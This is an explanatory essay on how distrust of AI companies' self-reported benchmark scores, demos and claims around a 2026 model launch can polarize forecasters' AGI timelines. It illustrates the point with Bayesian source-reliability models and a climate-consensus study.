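# Trust in AI developers' self-reported results and why it can drive forecasters apart

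## AI companies' results as evidence about timelines

Much of the public evidence about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing comes from the companies that build it. When a developer releases a new model, it usually publishes test scores, filmed demonstrations and a few figures from inside the company. A self-reported result is a score, capability or internal figure that a developer publishes about its own system. Forecasters use these results to estimate timelines, which are predictions of when AI will reach some stated level, such as doing most human intellectual work. Developers profit when customers and investors read the results favorably, so forecasters can't treat them quite as neutral measurements and have to decide how much to believe.

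People reacted very differently to OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people in all areas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that weekend that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a researcher and longtime critic of such claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds.

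Part of that quarrel is about what AGI means. OpenAI's charter reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Huang, on a podcast in March, meant an AI that can create a billion-dollar company. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have a ten-point list of things a well-educated adult can do, which by Roytburg's account includes mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay. Someone could accept every number OpenAI published and still think that AGI by the Marcus and Brundage list is far off. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's written launch materials don't formally claim AGI. Marcus's complaint that Huang "gave no evidence and no definitions," quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares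 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), was partly about definitions, and trust can't settle a disagreement about those. Trust becomes the issue when people have the same level of AI in mind and still react differently to the same report.

### What companies publish, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that announced the Astra model, is a convenient example because it contains most of the kinds of claims developers make. Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model (the *Results* page of ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs AI tests, has an entry for GPT-6.2 dated November 17, 2026).

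Most of this evidence consists of benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and how far an outsider can check a score depends on who holds the tasks and who ran the test. ARC Prize owns ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which models play small games without instructions. It ran OpenAI's Astra on the games itself and published the scores and costs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI for those results. The scores hardest to check are those OpenAI's table labels "Internal," which cover design, data science, medicinal chemistry and how often the model makes things up. OpenAI wrote, ran and scored these tests itself. According to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the model's technical document has "barely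 any details" about the test of how often it makes things up, not even the number of test items.

Many scores fall in between, where the company ran the test itself but used someone else's benchmark. An outsider with access to the model can repeat such a test and may get a different number even if no one lied. The result depends on the harness (the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools and memory) and on how much computing the tester lets the model use. OpenAI notes that its scores are the maximum at any effort setting, and that it ran its models in a research environment or through its developer interface, whose output may differ slightly from what people get in ChatGPT. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that these settings typically keep changing in the final days before a launch. He would like companies to report what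 changed whenever they revise a figure.

Most people form their first impression of a model before they can test it. Willison, an independent software developer, follows these releases closely, but in his launch-day blog entry *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he said he hadn't tried the model yet. He could only note that it seemed to beat its main rival on most of OpenAI's "self-reported benchmarks."

Demonstrations are easier to understand but harder to evaluate as evidence. Axios reported that in one video Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that the clips in its post are edited excerpts. Once a model is on sale, anyone can give it a similar task. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, asked the previous model, GPT-5.6, to move his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It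 succeeded, but he told Roytburg that he had to babysit it for three hours. Customers can't learn from such tests how many attempts the company made before it got the one it filmed. A mathematical proof is easier to evaluate because a mathematician can check it line by line without using the model, and OpenAI published two proofs about prime numbers with the launch.

The post also uses praise from outsiders to gain credibility. Several are customers, and two of these, the trading firm Jane Street and the software company Cognition, base their praise on their own internal benchmarks, which readers can't check either. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls Astra "the best model we've ever tested." In his own organization's announcement he added "we are not claiming that it is AGI," which Live Science quoted in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Both statements are genuine, but a company can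 mislead with true statements if it picks them from a larger set that it doesn't show. This selective reporting is a more ordinary worry than outright invention.

Companies also report facts about their internal operations, which outsiders have little means of auditing. OpenAI said that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialized chips, and that for the first time other models had a significant role in supervising the training. Huang's post about Astra first gave the number of chips as 300,000, before he deleted it and wrote 100,000, and an ordinary reader could not tell which was right. Figures on how much of a company's research or programming its models now do are also hard to audit. They matter more to timelines than most test scores, because AI that speeds up AI research would bring every later stage forward.

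A developer's warnings about its own model are hard to interpret because they sound like admissions but can also work as marketing. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety rules, meaning that the model might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. On the day that Huang declared AGI, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). These statements could be honest warnings made against OpenAI's own interest. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* called the timing "a little suspect," given that OpenAI was under pressure from much cheaper rivals, and describing a product as too powerful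 to understand can help justify a higher price. However, OpenAI also slowed the release to add safety tests, and the version it sells refuses the more advanced cyber tasks. These restrictions make a pure marketing explanation less convincing, but the refusals also prevent ordinary customers from testing the claim, leaving it to be checked by whichever outside experts OpenAI gives access.

### How a report changes a belief

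Probability theory gives a standard way to say how much a report should move someone, and a medical test shows it most simply. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance that a patient has a certain disease. This is her prior, the probability she gives to a claim before the new evidence comes in. She orders a test that comes out positive for 80% of people who have the disease and for 30% of people who don't. The result is positive. Her new probability, the posterior, follows from Bayes' rule:

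posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so the doctor's prior odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which here is 0.8/0.3, or about 2.67. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.67, which is a probability of 40%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 such patients, 20 are ill and 16 of them test positive. The other 80 are healthy and 24 of them test positive, so 16 of the 40 patients who test positive are ill.

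A likelihood ratio above 1 raises belief, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. (The test's figures come from Henderson and Gebharter's *Synthese* paper *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, which inverts the ratio, so the directions swap in its formulas.) The ratio is useful for thinking about Marcus's question to Huang. A financial motive doesn't make Huang's statement false, but it raises the chance that he would have said the same thing about a lesser model. A listener who thinks he would have said it whatever Astra could do has a ratio of 1 and should not change her belief.

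The "report" in the formula also means the specific result announced, compared with what the listener expected. Good news can move her forecast later if she expected better news. Halperin argues that investors who expected AI to bring very fast growth would push real interest rates up. He pointed Roytburg to work by two MIT economists, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that yields on long-term US government bonds tend to fall when a major model comes out, by over a tenth of a percentage point on average. To Halperin, this suggests that the market "on average has been disappointed." Fear of AI could also explain the drop, since frightened investors might buy Treasuries, which would lower yields too. Either way, two people who trust a company equally can move their forecasts in opposite directions after its announcement if they expected different things.

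### Contrary updating and polarization

The doctor who went from 20% to 40% might have a colleague who started at 80%. If he reads the test as she does, the positive result takes him to 91%. Both estimates have risen, but the doctors still disagree, which is unsurprising because they started in different places and one test wasn't enough to bring them together.

The gap can grow even when no one moves in the opposite direction to anyone else. A doctor who starts at 2% rises only to about 5% on the same result, so the gap between her and the doctor who went from 20% to 40% widens from 18 points to 35. Another doctor also starts at 20% but is convinced that the laboratory mixed up the samples, so he stays at 20% and now disagrees with the colleague who went to 40%.

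Contrary updating is the stranger case, in which two people move their beliefs in opposite directions on the same evidence. It can't happen if they agree on what a positive result means, because then they share one likelihood ratio. They need to differ about something else that affects the result. Henderson and Gebharter give an example, adapted from a 2014 paper by Jern and colleagues, in which the patient's blood sugar interferes with the test. Two doctors, Alice and Bob, agree on how often the test comes out positive in each situation:

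| | High blood sugar | Low blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| Patient has the disease | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Patient doesn't have the disease | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the patient's blood sugar is high. For her, the chance of a positive result is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the patient has the disease and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40 if not, a likelihood ratio of 1.85. Bob thinks there is only a 20% chance, and the same arithmetic gives him 0.26 and 0.70, a ratio of about 0.37. So the positive result is evidence for the disease to Alice and evidence against it to Bob. If Alice was 80% confident that the patient had the disease before the test and Bob was 20% confident, she ends at 88% and he ends at 8%.

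This is polarization, which is contrary updating that leaves two people further apart than they were. Contrary updating can also bring people together. If the doctors swapped their opinions about the disease but kept their opinions about blood sugar, Alice would climb from 20% to 32% and Bob would drop from 80% to 60%. They also don't need to disagree about the disease beforehand to polarize. If both start at 50%, the positive result moves Alice to 65% and Bob to 27%. The direction each of them moves doesn't depend on what they already thought about the disease.

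Alice and Bob are both rational here only in the sense that each starts from their own beliefs and updates by Bayes' rule. Those beliefs may still be inaccurate. A blood sugar reading would show that one of them had leaned toward the wrong answer, and perhaps that doctor should have known better, but neither mishandled the test result. In the same way, a forecaster can reason correctly from a badly mistaken view of a company.

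Psychologists often attribute polarization to biased assimilation, in which people's existing opinions distort how they take in evidence. In the most-cited experiment, from 1979, Lord and colleagues took people who disagreed about whether the death penalty deters crime and had them read two fictional studies, one supporting each side. The researchers reported that their subjects polarized, though others later criticized the method. The doctors' example shows that divergence alone doesn't prove bias, but it doesn't rule bias out either. Even if a Bayesian could have reached the same conclusion as a real person, that person may have got there by wishful thinking.

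In forecasting AI, the company's announcement corresponds to the test result, and trust might correspond to blood sugar. Trust here means the probability a listener assigns, before hearing a report, to its source being reliable. Whether low trust only weakens the report or makes it count as evidence for the opposite conclusion depends on how she thinks an unreliable company behaves, especially whether she expects it to make bigger claims when it has less to show. This raises a theoretical question about when skepticism or deference toward a company's report can split careful forecasters, and an empirical question about how much of their actual disagreement about timelines comes from this and how much existed before any company reported results.

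## When distrust of a source reverses the effect of its report

Suppose a company announces that its new model can do a month of a software engineer's work without help. Before the announcement, two forecasters, Clara and David, each gave this a 30% chance. Clara is 80% sure that the company is reliable, while David is only 10% sure. Their estimates after the announcement depend on how they think an unreliable company behaves.

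### Sources that are either right or random

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple answer in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, and Henderson and Gebharter build on it. A reliable source is always right. An unreliable one is a randomizing source, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth, and it says yes with a fixed probability *a*. The chances of hearing a yes are then:

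| | Reliable source | Unreliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | 1 | a |
| Claim is false | 0 | a |

A randomizing source can favor one report over another. For example, a company that would announce a breakthrough 90% of the time, whatever its model could do, has a = 0.9.

Let r stand for the listener's trust. If the claim is true, a reliable company certainly says yes and an unreliable one does so with probability a, which together make r + a(1 − r). If the claim is false, only an unreliable company says yes, and the probability is a(1 − r). Dividing the first expression by the second gives:

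likelihood ratio = 1 + r/(a(1 − r))

For anyone with some trust in the source, the ratio is 1 plus a positive amount, so a yes always raises her belief. With a = 0.9, Clara's ratio is 5.4 and she goes from 30% to 70%. David's is 1.12 and he goes to 32.5%. His distrust removes nearly all of the announcement's effect, but more distrust couldn't turn it into evidence against the claim, because with no trust at all he would stay at 30%. Clara and David now disagree by 37.5 points, although they started in agreement and moved in the same direction.

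How far a claim moves each estimate also depends on a. If both thought an unreliable company would make such a claim only 20% of the time, David's estimate would rise to 40% and Clara's to 90%. A high a makes bad news more informative, because an unreliable company would then rarely report failure. If a company with a = 0.9 announced that its model had failed at the engineering work, David's estimate would drop from 30% to 17%. So someone who ignores a company's boasts can still reasonably pay attention to its admissions, provided he is sure they are real admissions and not another form of advertising.

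The doctors in the blood sugar example moved in opposite directions, and it isn't obvious why Clara and David can't. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) identifies which arrangements of three variables (a claim, a piece of evidence and one other factor) allow polarization between people who agree on how the variables affect each other. As Henderson and Gebharter explain the result, polarization is impossible if the claim affects the evidence only through the other factor. For example, a disease might raise a marker in the blood, and the test might respond only to that marker. Everyone then has the same likelihood ratio. Polarization becomes possible if the other factor affects the evidence alongside the claim, as blood sugar did, because people who disagree about that factor get different ratios.

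Trust is in the same position as blood sugar, so the arrangement of variables allows polarization. However, the probabilities in Bovens and Hartmann's table rule it out, because an unreliable source is equally likely to say yes whether the claim is true or false. Low blood sugar, by contrast, made a positive test more likely in healthy patients than in ill ones. For one report to lower David's confidence in the claim, he has to believe that an unreliable company is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true.

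In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern, Chang and Kemp found by simulation that polarization was "relatively common" among the models they considered. This result is a count of models, so it doesn't measure how often real people polarize, which depends on whether they hold the beliefs those models require.

### Companies that boast more when they have less to show

David would lower his estimate after the announcement only if he thought an unreliable company was anti-reliable, meaning more likely to announce the result if it were false than if it were true. Suppose both forecasters think that an unreliable company would announce the engineering result with probability 0.9 if it were false and 0.6 if it were true. For David, the chance of the announcement is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64 if the claim is true and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 if it is false. His likelihood ratio is 0.79, so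 he falls from 30% to about 25%. Clara's ratio is still 5.1, so she rises to about 69%. They move in opposite directions even though they started with the same estimate and agree about how unreliable companies behave.

To find out how much distrust this takes, call the two probabilities b (an unreliable company makes the claim when it is false) and c (it makes the claim when it is true). The announcement lowers belief when r + c(1 − r) is less than b(1 − r), which simplifies to:

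r/(1 − r) < b − c

In the example, b − c is 0.3, so the announcement counts against the claim for anyone whose trust is below about 23%. Because b and c are probabilities, b − c can't be more than 1, so this threshold can't exceed 50%. A person whose trust is at least 50% will therefore never lower her probability for the claim, whatever she thinks an unreliable company would do.

Most reasons a company might have to exaggerate only raise *a*. Walsh's point about fundraising, for example, is a reason to give OpenAI's announcements less weight. To treat them as evidence of slow progress, a listener has to think that the pressure to make them is stronger when progress is slow. That could be true, since a company that has run into technical trouble and needs money within months has a lot to gain from a bold claim, while one with a very strong model might keep quiet to avoid attention from rivals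 and regulators. But the company with the strong model also wants customers, has more to show them, and doesn't have to worry about being exposed. If outsiders can test a claim within weeks, such as a score on a public benchmark, even an unscrupulous company probably makes it more often when it is true. Anti-reliability is more plausible for claims that no one can check for years, such as that AGI is close.

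If David drops to 25% when the company makes the claim, he also has to rise to about 45% when it doesn't. Before the launch he thinks there is a 76% chance of the announcement, and his two possible estimates, weighted by their likelihood, must average out to the 30% he started with. The same holds for any Bayesian, because someone who expects news to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already. A skeptic who counts both a boast and the lack of one as signs of weakness isn't reasoning from this model or any other Bayesian one. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that predictable polarization is therefore irrational on standard Bayesian assumptions, whatever people trust, and lists Henderson and Gebharter's paper among those the point applies to. (He goes on to reject the standard assumptions, because he thinks people who polarize predictably can be rational.) So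 distrust may explain why David moved down after one launch, but it can't justify him in expecting next year's launches to move him down further on balance.

Some evidence suggests that people treat certain sources as anti-reliable. In *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2015) asked 91 people to rate how convincing claims were from 0 to 10, first without a speaker and then with one. One claim was that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough, and the speaker was either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Other unreliable speakers were an oven salesperson on commission and a five-year-old with a toy weather station. On average, reliable speakers raised the ratings by 1.9 points and unreliable ones lowered them by 0.72.

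The drop is interesting because a randomizing source shouldn't lower belief at all, but it's small and can be explained in other ways. People may have given the bare claim some credit because it came from researchers, then withdrawn that credit when they learned who was supposed to be making it. The average also mixes salespeople, who have a motive to mislead, with a child who doesn't. In discussing persuasion that backfires, *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) mentions that listeners may also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. For example, if a car seller praises only the radio, a buyer can believe the praise and still think less of the car.

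### True results from a set that the reader can't see

The same reversal can happen with a product demonstration. Suppose a company publishes one video of its model completing a difficult task. A strong model succeeds on each attempt with probability 0.5 and a weak one with probability 0.2. Clara and David both believe the video is real. Clara assumes the company made one attempt, so her likelihood ratio for the model being strong is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. David assumes it made ten attempts and published every success, so he infers one success and nine failures. A strong model would succeed exactly once in ten attempts about 1% of the time (10 × 0.5 × 0.5⁹), and a weak one about 27% of the time (10 × 0.2 × 0.8⁹), so his ratio is about 0.04. If both started with a 30% probability that the model is strong, Clara is now at 52% and David is below 2%.

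This reversal is far larger than the one the anti-reliable company produced, and it doesn't require anyone to have lied. Each additional failure multiplies the ratio by 0.5/0.8, so the reversal begins at three attempts, where the ratio is slightly below 1. If David isn't sure whether there were one or ten attempts, the video still counts against the model as long as he thinks the chance that the company made only one is below about 46%.

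However, this depends heavily on the assumption that the company published every success. If David thinks it would have released just one video no matter how many attempts worked, then he learns only that at least one of the ten did. That is almost certain for a strong model and 89% likely for a weak one, a ratio of 1.12, which raises his probability that the model is strong to 32%. People often call both situations "cherry-picking", although the video is evidence against a strong model if the company published every success, and nearly uninformative if it would have released only one. Launch videos seem closer to the second case, since a company has little reason to show the same skill twice. Tables of benchmark scores may be closer to the first. If a company normally prints every score on which it leads, and this time prints three where it used to print ten, a reader can reasonably wonder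 whether it still leads on the other seven.

Clara and David could resolve most of their disagreement if the company told them how many attempts it had made and they believed the number, because they would then have the same likelihood ratio. A similar disclosure from an anti-reliable company would not help, because the problem is whether to believe what the company discloses.

### When two sources disagree

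Forecasters usually hear from more than one source. A company may say its model has reached some level while a third-party evaluator that tested the model says it hasn't. Henderson and Gebharter show that people can polarize on mixed reports like these even when all the unreliable sources are randomizing. Their example is a murder trial in which police report finding a weapon at the defendant's house, but the DNA on the body isn't his.

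In their numerical example, Alice starts out 75% confident in the claim and Bob 25%. Alice gives the source that says yes (the company, say) a 60% chance of being reliable and the source that says no (the evaluator) a 40% chance. Bob gives the company 40% and the evaluator 60%. An unreliable source says yes 40% of the time. The formula for a yes gives Alice a ratio of 4.75 for the company's report. For a no, the ratio is (1 − a)(1 − r) divided by r + (1 − a)(1 − r), which gives Alice 0.47 for the evaluator's report. If the two sources are independent, the ratios can be multiplied. Alice's combined ratio is then 2.25, while Bob's ratios of 2.67 and 0.29 multiply to 0.76.

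Alice therefore rises from 75% to about 87%, and Bob drops from 25% to about 20%. Neither is especially cynical, since each gives the less trusted source a 40% chance of being perfectly reliable. Both adjust in the right direction on each report, but Alice moves more on the yes and Bob moves more on the no. If both had started at 50%, Alice would have ended at 69% and Bob at 43%.

The reversal depends on how much more a person trusts one source than the other. Someone who distrusts companies and evaluators equally updates in the same direction as someone who trusts them equally, because for both the direction depends only on *a*. General cynicism about AI news therefore can't polarize people through this mechanism.

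Henderson and Gebharter also calculate what share of the possible combinations of trust values produces polarization. If a is 0.5, anyone who trusts the company more than they trust the evaluator moves up, and anyone who trusts it less moves down. Half of all possible pairs of trust values lie on each side. Polarization requires that the person who started higher moves up and the other moves down, which happens in a quarter of the combinations. This is the maximum. The share shrinks if a is further from 0.5 or if more reports point one way than the other, and adding equal numbers of reports on both sides doesn't raise it. The calculated share would be a prediction about actual people only if every combination were equally common. People who expect fast progress may well trust AI companies more than average, which would make polarization more frequent than the calculation suggests.

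The paper acknowledges that its model probably doesn't explain the death penalty experiment, because the subjects read about both studies on identical cards and had no obvious reason beforehand to trust one more than the other. It considers the model a better fit for later experiments, in which only some subjects polarized, and not very often. It argues that if bias were the cause, polarization should appear more regularly.

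Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the sources are independent, and sources on AI often aren't. An evaluator may depend on the company for access to the model, and a magazine article may only repeat the company's announcement. If Clara, who went to 70% on the announcement in the Bovens and Hartmann model, counted such an article as a second, equally trusted source, she would go to 93% without having learned anything. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives the example of two doctors who make the same diagnosis. The doctors might have had similar training, looked at the same test results or talked to each other, and each possibility calls for a different correction. Pilditch and colleagues report that ordinary people tend to miss the redundancy when sources share evidence. Most forecasters belong to a network of people who all talk to one another, and the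 paper argues that the standard Bayesian tools, which can handle a few dependent sources, can't in their current form represent even a small network of this kind.

### Trusting people who already agree

The model assumes that Alice and Bob have different levels of trust, without explaining why. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) examines what happens when people trust sources that share their opinions. Its motivating example is the decades-long dispute among Lyme disease researchers over whether the infection can persist after a short course of antibiotics. Both camps want to help patients and can read the same studies, but one side regards the other as quacks and is in turn suspected of serving industry interests.

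In the simulations, groups of 2 to 20 scientists choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B works more often, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse than A. Those who think B is probably better try it repeatedly and share their results with everyone. Those who prefer A learn nothing new from using it, so they depend on the others for information about B.

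When a colleague reports a result, each scientist asks how likely it is that the result really occurred. Her answer depends on the distance d between her confidence in B and the colleague's, and on a number m that sets how quickly distance turns into mistrust:

probability that the result occurred = 1 − d × m × (1 − p)

Here p is how likely she thought the result was before she heard the report. She then averages the belief she would have if the result had occurred and the belief she would have if it hadn't, weighted by how likely she now thinks each case is. This is Jeffrey's rule, which extends Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence. When d × m reaches 1, the report leaves her probability for the result at p, so she ignores it. O'Connor and Weatherall ran one version in which mistrust stops growing at this point. In a second version it keeps growing, so a report from someone very distant pushes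 her the opposite way, which they call "anti-updating."

For example, take a scientist who gives B a 30% chance of being better. She hears of a result that has an 80% chance of occurring if B is better and a 50% chance if it is worse. With m = 2, her new belief depends on who reports it:

| Colleague's confidence in B | Without anti-updating | With anti-updating |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 41% |
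| 55% | 35% | 35% |
| 80% | 30% | 30% |
| 99% | 30% | 26% |

Small differences can grow over time in this way. In one of their examples, two scientists start at 60% and 30%, and a good result for B moves them to 88% and 45%. Both are closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so the more doubtful scientist will give the next result less weight.

Without any mistrust, every simulated community reached a consensus, usually the correct one. With mistrust but no anti-updating, 50% of the runs across all settings ended in lasting disagreement, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings tried. They also count any stable split as polarization, even if one camp is a single person. In this version, the doubters have stopped listening to the others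 by the end of the simulation, and the others' confidence in the correct belief has risen above 99%. Anti-updating made lasting disagreement slightly more common, drove the doubters' confidence in that belief below 1%, and usually left more of the community with the wrong belief.

This result supports trusting people more only if the sources deserve it. Every scientist in the simulations shares honest and complete data, so mistrust can only do harm. O'Connor and Weatherall contrast this with the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which cigarette companies set up in 1954 and which selectively shared misleading results. They cite a related model by Holman and Bruner in which one participant is biased and the others do better if they can learn to discount that participant's evidence. This model seems closer to the case of AI companies. For Lyme disease, O'Connor and Weatherall suggest having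 a neutral group review the evidence, in the hope that each camp would find the group's views closer to its own than the opposing camp's are.

Agreement on other subjects can also affect trust. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extended the simulation to several unrelated questions and let the scientists base their trust on how far they agreed across all of them. The community split into factions whose members held the same set of beliefs. People who object to an AI company's politics or its treatment of artists might similarly discount its benchmark scores, although the simulation shows only that this is possible.

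### What the models assume about the listener

"Trust" means different things in different models. Bovens and Hartmann define it as the probability that a source is perfectly reliable, and in their model the worst source answers at random. In the philosopher Erik Olsson's model, the listener considers every possible level of accuracy, from always wrong to always right. Merdes and colleagues set out the equations, in which the likelihood ratio of a yes is M/(1 − M), where M is the listener's average estimate of how often the source tells the truth. This ratio is 1 when M is 0.5, so she learns nothing from a source she considers as accurate as a coin toss. When M is below 0.5, a yes makes her think the claim is less likely. For example, a forecaster who gives a claim a 30% chance and thinks a company tells the truth 40% of the time drops to 22% after the company says the claim is true.

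So mild distrust is enough to reverse a report's effect in Olsson's model, while no amount is enough in Bovens and Hartmann's. If David's 10% meant that the company's claims are true one time in ten, his confidence in the claim should fall from 30% to below 5%. People who say they don't trust a company rarely mean this, and more often mean that it would have said the same thing whether or not it was true, which fits Bovens and Hartmann's model better. A listener would also need some reason beyond the reports themselves to conclude that a company is usually wrong. When Merdes and colleagues simulated listeners who began with mild trust and no opinion about the claim, ten reports from a consistent liar didn't reveal the lying, because the reports agreed with each other just as true ones would.

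Bovens and Hartmann's idea of a reliable source is also too strict for a company, because they assume that it never makes a mistake and honest developers sometimes do. Both models assume that a listener's trust in the source is independent of her prior belief in the claim. This is reasonable in a murder trial, where the defendant's guilt doesn't affect the honesty of the police. It's more doubtful for a company, which might become less honest because its research was going badly. It may also be wrong about forecasters, who might trust a company because its optimism matches their own, as O'Connor and Weatherall's scientists do. O'Connor and Weatherall call that habit justifiable but don't claim it is rational. If forecasters' trust comes from their timelines, it can't be the original cause of their disagreement, even if it makes the disagreement worse.

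Henderson and Gebharter also assume that people agree about how an unreliable source behaves and differ only in how likely they think a source is to be unreliable. Forecasters may disagree about the behavior too. Suppose Clara lowers her probability that the company is reliable to 10%, the same as David's. She thinks an unreliable company would make the engineering claim 90% of the time whether or not it was true, so the announcement moves her from 30% to 32.5%. He thinks an unreliable company would make the claim 90% of the time if it were false and 60% if it were true, so he drops to 25%. They would still give the same answer to a survey question about how much they trust the company.

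## Climate scientists' consensus in the United States and Australia

In *Rational Irrationality*, Cook and Lewandowsky (2016) used reactions to a message about climate change to infer how people expect a source they distrust to behave. They told some Americans and Australians that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, and compared them with people who hadn't seen the message. Australians who saw it were more likely to accept human-caused warming, whatever their politics. In the United States, the strongest supporters of free markets were less likely to accept it if they had seen the message.

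### The experiment

Cook and Lewandowsky surveyed 325 Americans in February 2013 and 400 Australians that April. An online survey company selected participants to roughly match each country's population by age, gender and region. About half, chosen at random, read a short text with a graphic about the 97% figure. Some participants also saw a quotation from a highly qualified climate scientist, but Cook and Lewandowsky left this out of their main analysis because its effect was small and didn't depend on country or politics.

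Five questions then measured support for unregulated markets, which stood in for political outlook. Five more measured trust in climate scientists, and another five measured acceptance of human-caused warming. People also estimated what percentage of the long-term changes in temperature, sea level and extreme weather was due to humans, and what percentage of climate scientists agree about the cause. Those who hadn't seen the message put the agreement at 57% on average, and those who had seen it put it at 91%. The other effects depended on country:

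| Effect of the message | Australia | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | Higher, most of all among free-market supporters | Higher by a similar amount at all levels of free-market support |
| Acceptance of human-caused warming | Higher, most of all among free-market supporters | Higher among most people, lower among strong free-market supporters |
| Trust in climate scientists | No change | Lower among strong free-market supporters |

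The paper's abstract also mentions a drop in perceived agreement among strong free-market supporters in the US, but its results section describes a uniform rise. If the results section is right, these Americans accepted that climate scientists agree but were less inclined to think the scientists are correct.

The message had a small effect on acceptance. By the paper's measure of effect size, it accounted for about 1% of the variation, compared with about 26% for free-market support. The main evidence that politics changed the message's effect differently in the two countries comes from a statistical test. The result for acceptance narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff (p = 0.060), while the result for the percentage of climate trends due to humans narrowly met it (p = 0.042). Cook and Lewandowsky report that separate analyses of each country confirmed the pattern. For trust, the same test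 wasn't close to the cutoff (p = 0.34).

The researchers also questioned each person only once, so they never saw anyone's belief fall. They fitted a straight line to each group's answers, from weak free-market support to strong, and in the US the two lines cross toward the strong end. The height of each line at that end depends partly on the answers of people in the middle, so the crossing is weaker evidence about strong free-market supporters than a direct comparison of many of them would be.

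### The network and its fitted probabilities

To explain the pattern, Cook and Lewandowsky used a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to the variables it affects and probabilities that give the strength of each effect. Their network has four variables: a person's worldview (her support for free markets), her trust in climate scientists, the hypothesis that humans are causing warming, and the evidence, which is a consensus among climate scientists. A person's worldview affects both how much she trusts the scientists and what she believes about warming, and those two things affect how likely she thinks a consensus is.

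The arrows into the evidence are arranged as in the blood sugar example. Cook and Lewandowsky adapted the idea from Jern and colleagues, who had used a network to account for a 1975 experiment. In that experiment, devout Christians became more certain of their faith after reading a story that undermined it. If believers expect people to attack their religion with false evidence, another attack needn't count against it.

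A computer search found the eight probabilities that best matched the answers from each country. Four of them give the chance that climate scientists would agree that humans are causing warming:

| | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists trustworthy, humans causing warming | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Scientists trustworthy, humans not causing warming | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Scientists untrustworthy, humans causing warming | 0.04 | 0.94 |
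| Scientists untrustworthy, humans not causing warming | 0.84 | 0.48 |

In the fitted network, an American at the top of the free-market scale has an 18% belief in human-caused warming and 28% trust in climate scientists. If humans are causing warming, she thinks the chance of a consensus is 0.28 × 0.77 + 0.72 × 0.04, or about 0.24. If they aren't, it is 0.28 × 0.01 + 0.72 × 0.84, or about 0.61. Her likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so when she learns of the consensus her belief drops from 18% to 8%. Her trust drops from 28% to 7%, because she expected a consensus from untrustworthy scientists. The same calculation for an Australian at the top of the scale gives a rise from 5% to 16%, although the Australian sample had hardly anyone that extreme.

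The effect is much weaker for less extreme Americans. At 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the fitted probabilities imply a drop from 34% to 31%, and below about 0.7 the message raises belief.

Cook and Lewandowsky attribute the reversal to the 0.84 in the last row, which they interpret as an expectation that scientists would manufacture a consensus, perhaps by colluding or through groupthink. The reversal would disappear if this number fell below about 0.33 and the others stayed the same. But Australia's 0.48 is also above 0.33, and if the American had that value instead of 0.84, she would still drop from 18% to 13%.

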